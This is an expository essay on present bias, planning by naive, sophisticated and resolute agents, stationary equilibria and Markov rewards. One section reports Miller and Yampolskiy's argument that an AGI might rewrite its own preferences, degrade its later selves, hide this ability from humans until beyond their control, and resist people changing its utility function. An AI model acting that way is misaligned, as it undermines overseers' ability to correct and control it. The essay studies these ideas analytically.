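The film examples contain only a few decisions. *Planning Problems for Sophisticated Agents with Present Bias* (Kleinberg, Oren and Raghavan, 2016) studies tasks with any number of steps. It represents a task as a graph whose points are stages of the work and whose one-way connections are steps, each with a cost. An agent that must get from the start to the goal multiplies the cost of its next step by b, a number above 1, and counts all later costs at face value. This is the same as β = 1/b with no other discounting.

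They prove that a sophisticated agent's total cost is never more than b times that of the lowest-cost route. The proof works backwards from the goal, assuming at each point that the result holds from every later point. If the agent takes the first step of the lowest-cost route, it perceives the total cost as b times the cost of that step, plus the cost its later selves will incur, which is at most b times the lowest cost of finishing from there. This option therefore appears to cost at most b times as much as the lowest-cost route. The agent chooses an option that appears to cost no more than this, and the real cost is never higher than the apparent one.

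A naive agent has no such protection. Suppose a chore takes 1 unit of effort today, growing by 9 per cent a day, and the deadline is in thirty days. With b = 1.1, doing the chore now always seems to take 10 per cent more effort than it does, while waiting a day adds only 9 per cent, so the naive agent waits until the deadline and spends 13.3 units. The sophisticated agent does the chore today and spends 1. In general, the naive agent's loss can grow exponentially with the size of the task, however small its bias is.

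These are worst cases, and a naive agent can do better than a sophisticated one on a particular task. In one example by Kleinberg and colleagues, the sophisticated agent foresees a small lapse on a low-effort route, which is just enough to make it choose a high-effort route instead. The naive agent takes the low-effort route and lapses, but still spends only about 1/b as much effort as the sophisticated agent.

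When agents collect rewards instead of incurring costs, the guarantees are reversed. A naive agent always collects at least 1/b of the best possible total, while a sophisticated agent may collect an exponentially small fraction. For example, suppose a prize is worth 1 today and grows by 9 per cent a day for thirty days, and the agent can take it only once. A naive agent with b = 1.1 waits until the second-to-last day and gets 12.2. A sophisticated agent with the same b expects every later self to take the prize at once, so it takes 1 today. If the prize were unavailable on the second-to-last day, either agent would wait until the end and get 13.3, because waiting would gain 18.8 per cent from the day before and more from earlier days.

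Partial naivety matters a great deal when costs are involved. If the agent overestimates its bias, believing the factor is b′, its total cost is still at most b′ times the cheapest. If it underestimates its bias even slightly, its losses can again grow exponentially. In the chore example, an agent that has a factor of 1.1 but believes it is 1.08 expects to do the chore tomorrow, because a 9 per cent increase would outweigh an 8 per cent bias. It expects this every day, so it keeps putting the chore off and ends up with the full cost of 13.3. This is worrying because most people underestimate their present bias, according to a survey of the evidence that Kleinberg and colleagues cite.

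Larger incentives can also backfire. In another of their examples, b = 2 and a task begins with a step costing 3. The agent can then finish at a cost of 3, or postpone for free and finish later at a cost of 5. It gets a reward only if it finishes. If the reward is 9, the last self would give up, because a cost of 5 feels like 10. The middle self therefore has to finish promptly, and the first self, who sees a total cost of 6 + 3 = 9, is just willing to start. If the reward is 10, the last self would finish, so the middle self postpones. The first self then sees a total cost of 6 + 5 = 11 and never starts. A reward of 11 is enough to make the agent start.

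### Learning to predict oneself

A naive agent might learn from its repeated failures. *From Time-inconsistency to Time-consistency for Optimal Stopping Problems* (Hu and Zhou, 2024) studies an agent that must decide when to stop something, such as gambling or holding a share. After each attempt, the agent observes how it behaved and replans on the assumption that it will behave the same way again. Naive and sophisticated agents already agree about the last real decision, since no later choice can overturn it. Each round of replanning makes at least one earlier decision match the sophisticated agent's, so a problem with T periods needs at most T−1 rounds.

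The four Saturdays have three periods between them, so two rounds are enough. With the report, the naive person misses the film worth 13. After seeing this, they compare 3 now with half of 13 and write the report at once. In the next round they realize they would also write it in week 2, so they wait a week and miss the film worth 5, as a sophisticated person would. With the coupon, they also predict their own choices better each round, but the value of the film they see falls from 8 to 5 to 3.

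The procedure uses what the agent would do on every date, including dates it never reaches, and a person learning from experience doesn't see what they would have done on those dates. After the first round, the person with the report finishes it in week 1, so they never see that they would have finished it in week 2 anyway. O'Donoghue and Rabin also doubt that people learn so readily. They point out that people can know they are usually too optimistic about their projects and still be too optimistic about the current one.

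### Why should a later self obey?

A resolute person would save the coupon for the best film without anyone having to lock it away. The philosopher Edward McClennen defended this way of planning, which he called resolute choice, in 1990. He argued that people who can carry out a plan because they adopted it do better than people who must plan around the chance that they won't follow through, and that they avoid the cost of contracts and penalties.

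The argument works only if the resolute plan is better than the alternatives and the person can follow through on it. By the standards held at the start, no plan can beat the resolute one, because it is defined as the best plan by those standards. Whether the person can follow through is less certain. In the gym example, buying a membership is worth 1 if the agent then exercises and −1 if it doesn't, while staying at home is worth 0, so buying makes sense only if the agent is more than 50 per cent likely to exercise.

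The stakes are higher for the "potential addict" that the economist Peter Hammond described in 1976. At first this person prefers trying a drug and stopping to never trying it, and prefers never trying it to becoming addicted. After trying it, they prefer to continue. A naive person becomes addicted, a sophisticated person never starts, and a resolute person tries the drug and stops. If trying and stopping is worth 1, abstaining 0 and addiction −99, trying the drug is worth the risk only for someone more than 99 per cent sure of stopping. For most people abstaining looks wiser, even if resolute choice is rational for those who can manage it.

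Someone who can follow through on a plan may still ask why they should. On day 1 the gym fee is in the past, exercising is worth −1 and going home is worth 0. Having made a plan yesterday doesn't change those numbers. A defender of resolute choice can reply that the later self benefits from belonging to a person who keeps plans. That is true of the coupon, where every self prefers the resolute outcome to the sophisticated one. The week-3 self can choose between 8 and 6.5 only because earlier selves left the coupon unused, on the understanding that the week-3 self would wait too. The reply fails for the gym because the day-1 self, who has to do the work, doesn't benefit. Compared with never joining, the resolute plan gives the day-0 self a gain of 1 and the day-2 self a gain of 30, but the day-1 self a loss of 1. The day-1 self needs some other reason to follow the plan, and whether there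 is one depends on whose standpoint should count.

The objection also assumes that the day-1 self should decide as a separate agent. Gold (2013) explains in *Team Reasoning, Framing, and Self-Control* that when decision theory treats a person as a series of short-lived agents, the present agent can control later ones only by changing their incentives or options. Resolute choice then looks impossible from the outset. Gold instead uses team reasoning, in which members of a group ask what they should do together. A person who thinks of themselves as lasting from Monday to Friday can likewise ask what they should do over the whole week.

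Hammond's paper also contains an argument against both of the other approaches. According to the abstract in the University of Warwick's *Rational Individual Choice and Consequentialism*, under certain special assumptions, naive and sophisticated choices are "incoherent" unless they coincide, meaning that no single preference ranking can account for them. In the gym example, the sophisticated agent stays at home when all the options are available. If the gym removes the option of buying a membership and skipping the session, which the agent wasn't going to choose anyway, the agent buys and exercises. The naive agent ends up buying and skipping, but it would stay at home if those were the only two options. The resolute agent's choices always fit the single ranking it held on day 0.

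### Would an AI bind its later selves?

Miller and Yampolskiy apply these ideas to artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI with general abilities comparable to a human's. They argue that an AGI may well have time-inconsistent preferences, and that it would try to bind its later selves because it would regard them as agents who partly disagree with it.

An AGI can do this by rewriting its own preferences. If its weights are 1/(1+t), it could change them to 1/(1+t+m), where m is the number of periods since the change. At the gym, a day-1 self with m = 1 would value exercising at −16/2 + 30/3 = 2, so it would exercise. The rewritten agent is a resolute agent with a clock in its state. Miller and Yampolskiy also suggest cruder methods. The AGI might reduce its later self's intelligence and resources, or corrupt that self's information, so that following the old plan becomes safer than making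 a new one.

They expect inconsistent preferences because most discount functions produce them, and they argue that an unpredictable process would therefore "almost certainly" do so too. But training doesn't pick discount functions at random. Engineers usually specify exponential discounting, or a single score with no discounting. An AI's learned goals may differ from what the engineers specified, but the number of inconsistent functions is weak evidence of how likely one is to emerge. Human preferences are a more plausible source of inconsistency. An AI that each day adopted a present-biased person's current preferences as its own would inherit the inconsistency, while one that only predicted those preferences would not necessarily do so.

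The argument also requires the AGI to be sophisticated, because a naive one would expect its later selves to cooperate and would see no reason to bind them. Miller and Yampolskiy argue that a rational agent cannot, by definition, be content for its later self to choose differently, since its utility function already specifies how it wants to trade off rewards at different dates. This works if the agent cares only about the discounted sum of its own rewards. An agent that also valued leaving later choices open could accept some disagreement.

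Even an agent that wants to bind itself may gain little by doing so. Kleinberg and colleagues' bounds suggest that a sophisticated agent with a small present bias loses little by leaving its later selves free if it is minimising costs. If it is collecting rewards, it may lose almost everything, so it has a much stronger reason to bind itself.

Miller and Yampolskiy themselves list six reasons why an AGI might not rewrite its preferences, at least at first:

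- Its creators may have prevented it.
- It may dislike the change itself.
- It may have other ways to bind its later selves.
- It may want to hide the ability from humans until it is beyond their control.
- The change may use up valuable time.
- Under relativity, elapsed time depends on speed and gravity, so a later self could manipulate the clock that its preferences rely on.

Several of these would only change how or when the AGI binds itself. The time required could have a larger effect than they suggest, because rewriting, like the report, takes time now and brings its benefit later. An AGI that underestimated its own present bias might keep planning to do the rewriting tomorrow.

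Miller and Yampolskiy advise programmers to give an AGI time-consistent preferences if they can. This would remove the AGI's reason to overrule its later selves, but not its reason to resist people changing its preferences. Miller and Yampolskiy cite the AI researcher Stephen Omohundro's argument that AI systems would generally try to preserve their utility functions, and that argument also applies to consistent agents.

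## Whether a stationary policy can be optimal under present bias

An exponential discounter always has a stationary policy that all of its selves consider best. Present-biased selves disagree about what is best, so whether a stationary policy can be optimal depends on whether the policy is resolute, naive or sophisticated, and on whether the problem has an end.

### Problems that end

Skalse and Abate prove their main existence results for problems with finitely many states and actions in which every episode ends within a fixed number of steps. Every such problem has deterministic resolute, naive and sophisticated policies, whatever the discount function. The naive and sophisticated policies can always be chosen to be stationary as well, but some problems have no stationary resolute policy.

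Suppose an agent weights a reward t steps away by 1/(1+t), and in a certain state it can take 10 immediately or 16 one step later. If it starts in this state, it values the options at 10 and 16/2 = 8, so it takes the 10. If it starts one step earlier, it values them at 10/2 = 5 and 16/3 = 5.33, so it plans to wait for the 16. If episodes can start in either place, a resolute policy has to take the 10 on date 0 and wait on date 1, although the state is the same. When both starts are equally likely, the resolute policy is worth 7.67 on average, and no stationary policy is worth more than 7.5.

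Naive and sophisticated agents take the 10 in both cases because each self counts delays from its own date. The best plan from a given state is therefore the same whenever the agent gets there, so a naive policy can be stationary. For sophisticated agents, Skalse and Abate work backwards. In states where any action ends the episode, they choose the action with the highest reward. In states at most two actions from the end, later behaviour is already settled, so they can compare the current actions directly. Repeating this step assigns one action to every state.

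This argument works because no state can occur twice in an episode. Otherwise, an agent could keep returning to the same state without limit. A model of someone with thirty days to file a tax return therefore needs a separate state for each day, so the state already includes the day.

Ties can produce several sophisticated policies. In another of Skalse and Abate's examples, an agent can take 1/2 now or move to a state where it can take 1 on arrival or 2 a step later. Once there, the later self values both options at 1 and may choose either. The earlier self values the 1 at 1/2 and the 2 at 2/3, so it moves on if the later self will choose the 2, but may take the 1/2 if the later self will choose the 1. Under exponential discounting, an even mixture of two optimal policies is also optimal. Here, an even mixture of the sophisticated policy that takes the 1/2 and the one that moves on and takes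 the 2 isn't sophisticated, because it makes moving on worth 7/12 but still takes the 1/2 half the time.

### A task that can always wait

Suppose a person can do a task only once, with no deadline. Doing it gives them a utility of −4 that day and 10 the day after. They discount quasi-hyperbolically with β = 0.5 and δ = 0.9. From today's perspective, doing the task today is worth −4 + 0.5 × 0.9 × 10 = 0.5. Leaving it until tomorrow is worth 0.5 × (−0.9 × 4 + 0.81 × 10) = 2.25, if they will do it then. Never doing it is worth 0.

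The person has a choice only while the task is undone, so there are two deterministic stationary policies, "always do it" and "never do it". Neither is an equilibrium. A self who expects tomorrow's self to do the task would rather leave it, and a self who expects no later self to do the task would rather do it now and get 0.5.

Each self can be willing to follow a stationary policy if the policy randomises. Suppose every self does the task with probability p, and let X be the expected value of facing the undone task, judged without present bias. Doing the task at once is worth −4 + 9 = 5 when judged the same way, so X = 5p + 0.9(1−p)X, which gives X = 5p/(0.1 + 0.9p). Today's self values waiting at 0.5 × 0.9 × X = 0.45X. It is willing to randomise only if waiting is worth the same 0.5 as acting, so X must be 10/9 and p must be 1/36. The person then puts the task off for 35 days on average.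 Judged without present bias, this policy is worth 10/9, compared with 5 for doing the task at once.

There are also deterministic equilibria that depend on the date. If the next self who will do the task is n days away, waiting is worth 2.5 × 0.9^n, which is 0.515 for 15 days and 0.463 for 16. Suppose the selves on every 16th day do the task if it is still undone. Those selves act because skipping would mean a 16-day wait, and the selves on all other days wait because a later self will act within 15 days. No other spacing works, so there are 16 such schedules, one for each possible starting day. Each schedule becomes stationary if the state includes a clock that repeats every 16 days.

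A deadline selects one of these schedules. The last self will do the task, since 0.5 is better than nothing, and so will the selves every 16 days before that. Today's self therefore waits until the last chance if it is 15 days away, but does the task immediately if it is 16 days away. As the deadline moves further off, the completion date keeps cycling and never converges to a rule for the problem with no deadline.

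The naive person compares 0.5 today with 2.25 tomorrow, waits, and makes the same comparison every day, so they never do the task. A resolute person waits one day and then does it.

| Policy | What the person does | Deterministic? | Stationary? | Value to the first self |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resolute | Waits one day, then does the task | Yes | No | 2.25 |
| Naive | Never does the task | Yes | Yes | 0 |
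| Sophisticated, stationary | Does it with probability 1/36 each day | No | Yes | 0.5 |
| Sophisticated, by date | Does it on the next scheduled 16th day | Yes | No | 0.5 to 2.25 |

The naive policy is stationary, but no self would call it optimal, since each could get 0.5 by acting.

O'Donoghue and Rabin, in *Choice and Procrastination* (2001), show that extra options can make procrastination worse, because people may pass over a good task for a better one that they never do. Suppose the naive person has an easier task that takes 0.1 in effort and gives a reward of 2 the next day. If this is their only task, doing it today is worth 0.8 to them and leaving it until tomorrow is worth 0.765, so they do it at once. If they can do either this task or the harder one, but not both, they plan to do the harder one tomorrow and end up doing neither.

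### When an equilibrium exists

A stationary policy is an equilibrium if it is a best reply to itself, meaning that today's self can do no better than follow it when all later selves do. In the task example, suppose later selves do the task with probability p each day. Today's best reply is to do the task for certain if p is below 1/36 and to wait if p is above 1/36, so neither deterministic policy is an equilibrium. At exactly 1/36, today's self is indifferent between doing the task and waiting, so doing it with probability 1/36 is the only stationary equilibrium.

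Mathematicians use fixed-point theorems to show that such a crossing exists in general. Skalse and Abate do this for episodes that are certain to end eventually but have no maximum length. *Relaxed Equilibria for Time-Inconsistent Markov Decision Processes* (Bayraktar, Huang and colleagues, 2023) proves that endless problems with finitely many states have a stationary randomised equilibrium under general discount functions. The proof assumes that actions vary continuously, like the amount of effort to put in, and that small changes in the action have small effects. The discounted rewards must also have a finite sum, which excludes plain hyperbolic weights in most endless problems. *Time-Inconsistent MDPs with Entropy Regularization* (Cao and Wang, 2026) extends the existence result to infinitely many states that can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, and to rewards with no upper limit. Its framework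 also lets the evaluation depend on the date and state at which the person makes it, so the equilibrium may depend on the date.

Bayraktar and colleagues point out that only time-inconsistent agents need to randomise. Even in the task example, randomising doesn't benefit the self who does it, because acting and waiting are both worth 0.5. It instead makes earlier selves unsure whether they can leave the task to a later self. The equilibrium is therefore a little odd as a description of a person, since no self has a reason to act with probability 1/36 rather than some other probability.

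Skalse and Abate give an example with the same structure. An agent can choose a reward of 100 that arrives after 29 steps, or take a reward of 1 now and have a 99 per cent chance of facing the same choice two steps later. A reward t steps away is weighted by 1/(1+t), so the 100 is worth 3.33. If later selves will always take the 1, taking it now is worth 3.01, so the agent should choose the 100. If later selves will choose the 100, taking the 1 first is worth about 4.1, so the agent should take the 1. They conclude that every sophisticated policy in this problem randomises. This is true of stationary policies, but the agent can also follow a fixed schedule, choosing the 100 on every 34th visit and taking the 1 on all others, and no self can gain by deviating from it.

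Present bias doesn't always rule out a deterministic stationary equilibrium. In *The Optimal Equilibrium for Time-Inconsistent Stopping Problems*, Huang and Zhou (2018) study an agent that chooses when to stop and then receives a single nonnegative payoff. They show that a deterministic stationary equilibrium exists if the discount weight on a delay of i + j steps is at least the product of the weights on i steps and j steps. Exponential, hyperbolic and quasi-hyperbolic discounting all satisfy this condition.

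The one-off task falls outside this theorem because its cost comes before its benefit. Doing the task is worth 0.5 when judged on the day and 2.25 when judged a day earlier, whereas a single non-negative payoff never becomes more attractive when it moves further away. As with the report and the cinema coupon, the result depends on whether the cost or the reward is immediate.

Without the condition on weights, even these simpler problems can lack a deterministic stationary equilibrium. In one of Huang and Zhou's examples, an agent has an offer of 1. Each time it waits, an offer of 1 has an even chance of rising to 2, where it then stays. The weight on the next step is 3/4, and later weights are close to zero. If later selves will take whatever they are offered, waiting is worth 3/4 × 1.5 = 1.125, so the agent waits. If they will hold out for the 2, waiting is worth little more than 0.75, so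 the agent takes the 1. As with the one-off task, a schedule is still an equilibrium, because no self can gain by deviating if the selves on even dates would accept the 1 and those on odd dates would wait. This agent becomes more impatient as delays lengthen, which is the reverse of present bias.

### Choosing between several equilibria

Under quasi-hyperbolic discounting, accepting an offer and holding out for a better one can both be equilibria. With β = 7/12 and δ = 0.99, for example, waiting is worth 0.87 if later selves will accept an offer of 1, so today's self accepts too. If later selves will hold out for 2, waiting is worth 1.14, so today's self also holds out. Which equilibrium occurs depends on what each self expects later selves to do.

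In this case the selves at least agree that holding out is the better equilibrium, since it gives 1.14 instead of 1. Huang and Zhou prove that, under their condition on weights and some continuity assumptions, there is always an equilibrium at least as good as every other from every state, namely the one in which the agent stops in the fewest states.

The one-off task has no equilibrium that all the selves prefer. Today's self would most like the schedule on which tomorrow's self acts, but tomorrow's self would rather leave the task to the day after. However, no self who still faces the task does better under the stationary policy than under any of the 16 schedules. The stationary policy gives each such self exactly 0.5, while every schedule gives each of them at least 0.5, and most selves get more.

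There can also be infinitely many equilibria. Ekeland and Lazrak (2008), in *Equilibrium policies when preferences are time inconsistent*, study successive governments that each decide how much of an economy's output to save. They find a range of equilibria with different long-run levels of capital, because governments cannot coordinate their expectations of their successors. To choose among these equilibria, Ekeland and Lazrak suppose that successive governments can agree on one, which selects the equilibrium with the most long-run capital.

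Ekeland and Lazrak also cite a 1973 example by Bezalel Peleg and Menahem Yaari in which a problem with a fixed end has no deterministic equilibrium that depends only on the current state. The example is consistent with Skalse and Abate, who assume finitely many actions, so every self has a best one. When people can save any amount, a later self's behaviour may jump at some level of savings. An earlier self may then want to get as close as possible to that level without reaching it, so no amount is best. Such problems still have equilibria that depend on the history.

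### Computing an equilibrium

Policy iteration is a standard way to find an optimal policy for an exponential discounter. It starts with any policy, computes the value of each state under it, switches to the best action in each state given those values, and repeats. Each round makes the policy at least as good from every state, so with finitely many policies the process must end at an optimal one. Under present bias, today's self may prefer a change that yesterday's self would have opposed, so no single measure of value has to keep rising from round to round.

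Lesmana and Pun (2021), in *A Subgame Perfect Equilibrium Reinforcement Learning Approach to Time-inconsistent Problems*, solve this for problems with a fixed end by updating each date's action in reverse order. Their algorithm improves the last self's action first, then finds the previous self's best reply to the updated action, and so on back to the start. Updating an earlier self's action cannot change which action is best for a later self, so the updates don't undo each other.

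The algorithm must also track each reward's value from different dates. Under quasi-hyperbolic discounting, it needs only two values per state. The first is the value to the self in that state, which determines that self's action. The second is the value without present bias, which a self k steps earlier multiplies by βδᵏ. X in the task example is the second kind of value.

Endless problems have no last date to work backwards from, so Huang and Zhou update every state at once, replacing the policy with the best reply to it. If the problem has a fixed end, this gives the same answer as working backwards, because each round settles one more date. In their endless stopping problems, an agent that begins with "stop everywhere" stops in fewer states each round until it reaches an equilibrium, which may not be the best one. In the example with two equilibria, "accept" is already a best reply to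 itself, so the method stops there and never reaches the better policy of holding out.

Applied to the one-off task, this method alternates between "always" and "never". One remedy is to smooth the replies by rewarding randomness. Bayraktar and colleagues and Cao and Wang add to the reward a number λ times the policy's entropy, which measures how evenly the policy spreads its choices. The best reply then gives each action a probability proportional to e^(value/λ), the same form as Boltzmann rationality, so it changes gradually with the values instead of jumping between actions. As λ shrinks to zero, the equilibria of the smoothed problem lead to an equilibrium of the original one.

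Cao and Wang prove that policy iteration on the smoothed problem converges when discounting is strong enough, under further conditions on the rewards and on how the state can move. If the person cares little about the future, a change in later selves' behaviour has little effect on what today's self wants to do, so each round reduces the error by at least a fixed proportion. The method converged in their simulation with six states, weights that average 0.85^t and 0.10^t, and λ = 2.5. A smaller λ brings the smoothed problem closer to the original, but it also makes today's self respond more abruptly to changes in later selves' behaviour, so the proof requires stronger discounting.

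With weak discounting, the iteration can cycle even when the smoothed problem has only one equilibrium. In Cao and Wang's example, a person is stuck in a bad state and chooses the probability a of escaping it for good. Each step there carries a penalty of 2 + 4a, so the penalty is 4 higher for certain escape than for doing nothing. The discount weight at step t is the average of 0.99^t and 0.01^t, which is close to quasi-hyperbolic discounting with β = 0.5 and δ = 0.99, and λ is 0.01.

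If later selves will make almost no effort to escape, still being stuck on the next step is worth about −51 to the current self, so it is better to take a penalty of 4 and escape now. If later selves will almost certainly escape, being stuck on the next step is worth only about −3, so the current self would rather leave the penalty to them. Policy iteration computes each round's policy by assuming that later selves will follow the previous round's, so when discounting is weak, it switches between these two responses forever. In equilibrium, being stuck on the next step is worth almost exactly −4, and the person escapes with a probability just under a half at each step. The iteration cannot settle there, because a small error near the equilibrium grows more than tenfold each round.

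### Resolute plans that settle down

A resolute policy may have to change with the date, as in the choice between 10 and 16, but under quasi-hyperbolic discounting it has to change at most once. From the second step onwards, the first self's weights are βδ, βδ², βδ³ and so on, which are an exponential discounter's weights multiplied by βδ. Some deterministic stationary policy is therefore best from that step. If V is the exponential discounter's value function from the Bellman equation, the first action should maximise

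r(s,a) + βδ · Σ P(s′ | s,a) · V(s′)

In the exercise example with β = 0.75, the unfit person plans to rest today and start exercising tomorrow, so their plan is stationary only from the second day. The fit person's plan is stationary from the first day.

A policy is ultimately stationary if it may vary with the date up to some step and is stationary afterwards. In *Markov Decision Models with Weighted Discounted Criteria* (1994), Eugene Feinberg and Adam Shwartz study evaluators whose total combines several exponentially discounted sums, each with its own discount factor. They show that with finitely many states and actions, an ultimately stationary optimal policy always exists, though there may be no optimal stationary policy.

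Suppose the weight on date t is the average of 0.9^t and 0.3^t. The weight is multiplied by 0.6 from date 0 to date 1, by 0.75 from date 1 to date 2 and by 0.84 from date 2 to date 3, and this ratio rises towards 0.9. A resolute agent offered 10 now or 16 a step later takes the 10 on date 0, when the 16 is worth only 9.6, and waits on every later date. In general, the component with the largest discount factor eventually outweighs the others, which then matter only for breaking ties.

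Ultimate stationarity can also arise without present bias. Bäuerle, Pitera and Stettner (2026), in *Policy Stability and Ultimate Stationarity in Discounted Risk-Sensitive Stochastic Control*, consider an agent that discounts exponentially but also cares about risk. It replaces the expected value of its total discounted reward Z with (1/θ) ln E[e^(θZ)], where a negative θ means that it dislikes risk. Rewards i steps away are multiplied by γ^i in Z, so the agent treats distant gambles as small ones, and it is nearly indifferent to the risk in small gambles. This is equivalent to replacing θ with γ^i θ for rewards i steps away. They prove that a single stationary policy is optimal when θ is close enough to zero, so the agent's best policy can always stay the same after some date. They call the earliest such date the turnpike. They also found a false inequality in an earlier published proof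 of this result and supplied a new argument.

Suppose this agent chooses every day between a guaranteed reward of 4 and a coin toss for 10 or nothing, with discount factor γ = 0.9 and risk parameter θ = −1. Its best plan on day 0 is to take the 4 for the first 24 days and toss the coin every day after that. But if it planned again on day 24, treating that day as day 0, it would take the 4, so it is dynamically inconsistent even though it discounts exponentially. With infinitely many states, there may be no turnpike, meaning no day from which the best plan follows a fixed rule.

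### Recursive discounting

Some evaluators with unusual discounting have an optimal stationary policy. Bäuerle, Jaśkiewicz and Nowak (2020), in *Stochastic dynamic programming with non-linear discounting*, let the discount depend on the size of future utility instead of its delay. They define the value of a plan step by step, as today's utility plus the expected value of D(v), where v is the value tomorrow's self assigns to the rest of the plan and D is an increasing function. Ordinary discounting is the case D(v) = γv. The function can discount gains more heavily than losses, as some studies suggest people do.

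Today's self judges the future only by how tomorrow's self values it. Since D is increasing, if tomorrow's self prefers one plan to another whatever happens, today's self does too. The selves therefore never disagree, the values satisfy a version of the Bellman equation, and under some technical conditions a deterministic stationary policy is optimal.

If the evaluator instead discounts each possible sequence of rewards as a whole and then takes the expected value, the best policy can depend on the history. Suppose gains halve with each day of delay and losses shrink by a tenth. A person receives 10 or nothing on day 1, and on day 2 can accept an even chance of winning 30 or losing 8 on day 3. Seen from day 0, accepting after a reward of 10 is worth 5.26, compared with 5 for refusing. Accepting after a reward of nothing is worth −1.04, compared with 0 for refusing. The person should therefore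 accept only if they received 10 on day 1. Under the recursive method, the day-2 self always accepts, because they value the gamble at (15 − 7.2)/2 = 3.9 whatever happened on day 1.

Recursive discounting removes the conflict between selves by changing the evaluator. In the one-off task, the first self gives tomorrow a weight of 0.45, then discounts by a factor of 0.9 for each day after that. A recursive evaluator that gives tomorrow the same weight has D(v) = 0.45v, so it applies the factor of 0.45 again for every later day. It values doing the task now at 0.5 and leaving it until tomorrow at 0.45 × 0.5 = 0.225, so it does the task at once. This policy is stationary and optimal for the recursive evaluator, but the person's first self would prefer to wait a day.

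## Judgements that depend on the path taken

People often judge a sequence as a whole. For example, they may prefer a week of varied dinners to eating their favourite every night. Such judgements break the third assumption behind the stationary-policy theorem, that each reward depends only on the current step. Researchers call a reward non-Markov if it also depends on earlier steps. Someone can care about the path in this way for a lifetime without ever changing their mind.

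### A judge of whole trajectories

Suppose someone who wants variety eats out on two evenings and orders dish A or dish B each time. They score the two evenings 1 if the dishes differ and 0 if they don't. Nothing about the restaurant changes, so there is only one state. Under a deterministic stationary policy, they order the same dish both times and score 0. Under a stationary policy of ordering A with probability p, they get two different dishes with probability 2p(1−p), which is at most 1/2. Under a policy that depends on the last dish, they can order the other one and score 1.

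A policy that depends only on the date can also score 1 here, by choosing A on the first evening and B on the second. But if a friend picks the first dish by tossing a coin, such a policy scores 1/2 on average, while one that takes the first dish into account still scores 1.

This person is dynamically consistent because, after the first evening, they rank the trajectories that are still possible in the same order as before. This remains true when chance is involved, provided they judge a plan by its expected score. The expected score is a sum with one term for each event that might happen on the first evening, and what they do after an event affects only that event's term. The best plan therefore contains the best continuation after every possible event.

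A person becomes inconsistent when they are asked midway and ignore what has already happened. Suppose they also like A slightly more, which adds 0.1 each time they eat it. AB and BA now score 1.1, AA scores 0.2 and BB scores 0. They plan to have A and then B. On the second evening, if they think only about that evening's meal, A is worth 0.1 and B is worth 0, so they order A again and end up with 0.2. A sophisticated person would foresee this and order B first.

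Present-biased people similarly ignore the past when they start counting delays afresh each day. A resolute person keeps the day-0 weights and so judges by the same standard every day.

### What a reward per step can express

No per-step reward reproduces the dinner scores, even if the reward can depend on the date. AB has to beat AA, so B must earn more than A on the second evening, but BA also has to beat BB, which requires A to earn more than B that same evening. Changing the discount factor doesn't remove this conflict. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) uses an example with this structure to prove that some rankings of trajectories have no Markov reward.

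A Markov reward can still make one good plan optimal. A reward of 1 for A on the first evening and 1 for B on the second makes AB the best plan. But it also ranks BA last, below AA and BB, although the person likes BA as much as AB. This is harmless if the system always chooses both dinners, but not if the friend picks B first.

It also matters when engineers fit rewards to comparisons. Suppose the person compares each varied pair with each repeated pair equally often, and always prefers the varied one. The best-fitting Bradley–Terry rewards are the same for both dishes, so the fitted model predicts that the person will choose the varied pair only 50 per cent of the time.

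Abel and colleagues ask the same question about sets of acceptable policies. In a grid of squares, for example, a designer might accept any robot that always moves in a single direction, whichever it is. No Markov reward makes these four policies and no others optimal. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) proves that a set of policies is the optimal set for some Markov reward exactly when it consists of every policy that chooses from a fixed list of acceptable actions in each state. If moving left and moving up are both acceptable everywhere, then a robot that zigzags between them is acceptable too. For the same reason, no Markov reward makes it uniquely optimal to play rock, paper and scissors with equal probability.

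Abel and colleagues give an efficient way to check whether a particular task has this problem. They write the designer's requirements as linear inequalities in the unknown rewards, and a standard algorithm either finds rewards that satisfy them all or shows that none exist. They applied it to random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, typically with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some of the sets had no suitable reward, and the share of sets with a suitable reward fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. They also prove that a task can have a suitable reward in each of two environments but no single reward that works in both.

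Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, identify which condition on preferences does the work. They begin with the four axioms of expected utility theory, applied to prospects, meaning probability distributions over histories:

- The person can compare any two prospects.
- Their preferences contain no cycles.
- If they prefer one prospect to another, they still do when each is mixed with the same chance of a third (independence).
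- If they rank three prospects, some mixture of the best and the worst is exactly as good as the middle one.

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that such a person ranks prospects by the expected value of some score u for each history. We can then define the reward for each step as the amount by which the step changes the score. These rewards always add up to the total change in score, but calculating one may require a record of everything that has happened.

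Bowling and colleagues need a fifth axiom for a Markov reward. It requires that adding the same step to the start of two histories multiplies the difference between their scores by a factor between 0 and 1. This factor may depend on the step but not on the two histories. They prove that preferences satisfy all five axioms if and only if those preferences can be represented by a Markov reward with a discount factor that may vary from step to step.

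The dinner scores fail the fifth axiom. After either A or B, the better continuation is the other one. Multiplying a fixed difference between A and B by a factor of zero or more cannot reverse its sign, so it cannot produce both results. Hyperbolic weights also fail the axiom, because adding a step at the front halves the weight of the step that used to come first but cuts the weight of the one after it by only a third.

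A person who satisfies the first four axioms can evaluate whole trajectories consistently. Only the fifth axiom rules out judgements that depend on the path taken, so failing to find a Markov reward is no evidence that the person is confused or will change their mind.

### How much the system has to remember

Enlarging the state to include a summary of the past restores an optimal stationary policy if the summary meets two conditions. The current summary and the latest step must determine the next summary, and each reward must depend only on the summary, the ordinary state and the action. If there are also finitely many summaries and discounting is exponential, the original theorem applies to the enlarged problem.

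The number of states the system needs depends on what it must remember about past meals. Suppose the diner eats either dish A or dish B on each of thirty evenings and scores a point whenever a dish differs from the previous one. Remembering only the last dish takes three states (A, B and "nothing yet"), while keeping the full history takes more than a billion. If the diner instead cares about having eaten each dish equally often by the end, the system must track the difference between the two counts. That difference can grow with the length of the stay, so no fixed number of states is enough for stays of every length.

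One common way to organise such a memory is a reward machine, which consists of a finite list of stages, rules for which events lead from one stage to another, and rewards that depend on the stage. *RLAF* (Alinejad, Velasquez and colleagues, 2025) describes how to combine a reward machine with the ordinary states. The system tracks every pair of a state and a stage, so the number of states is multiplied by the number of stages. A delivery robot that must visit ten of a building's 100 rooms in a fixed order needs 11 stages, or up to 1,100 combined states. If it can visit them in any order, it has to remember which ones it has visited, which takes 1,024 stages, or up to 102,400 combined states.

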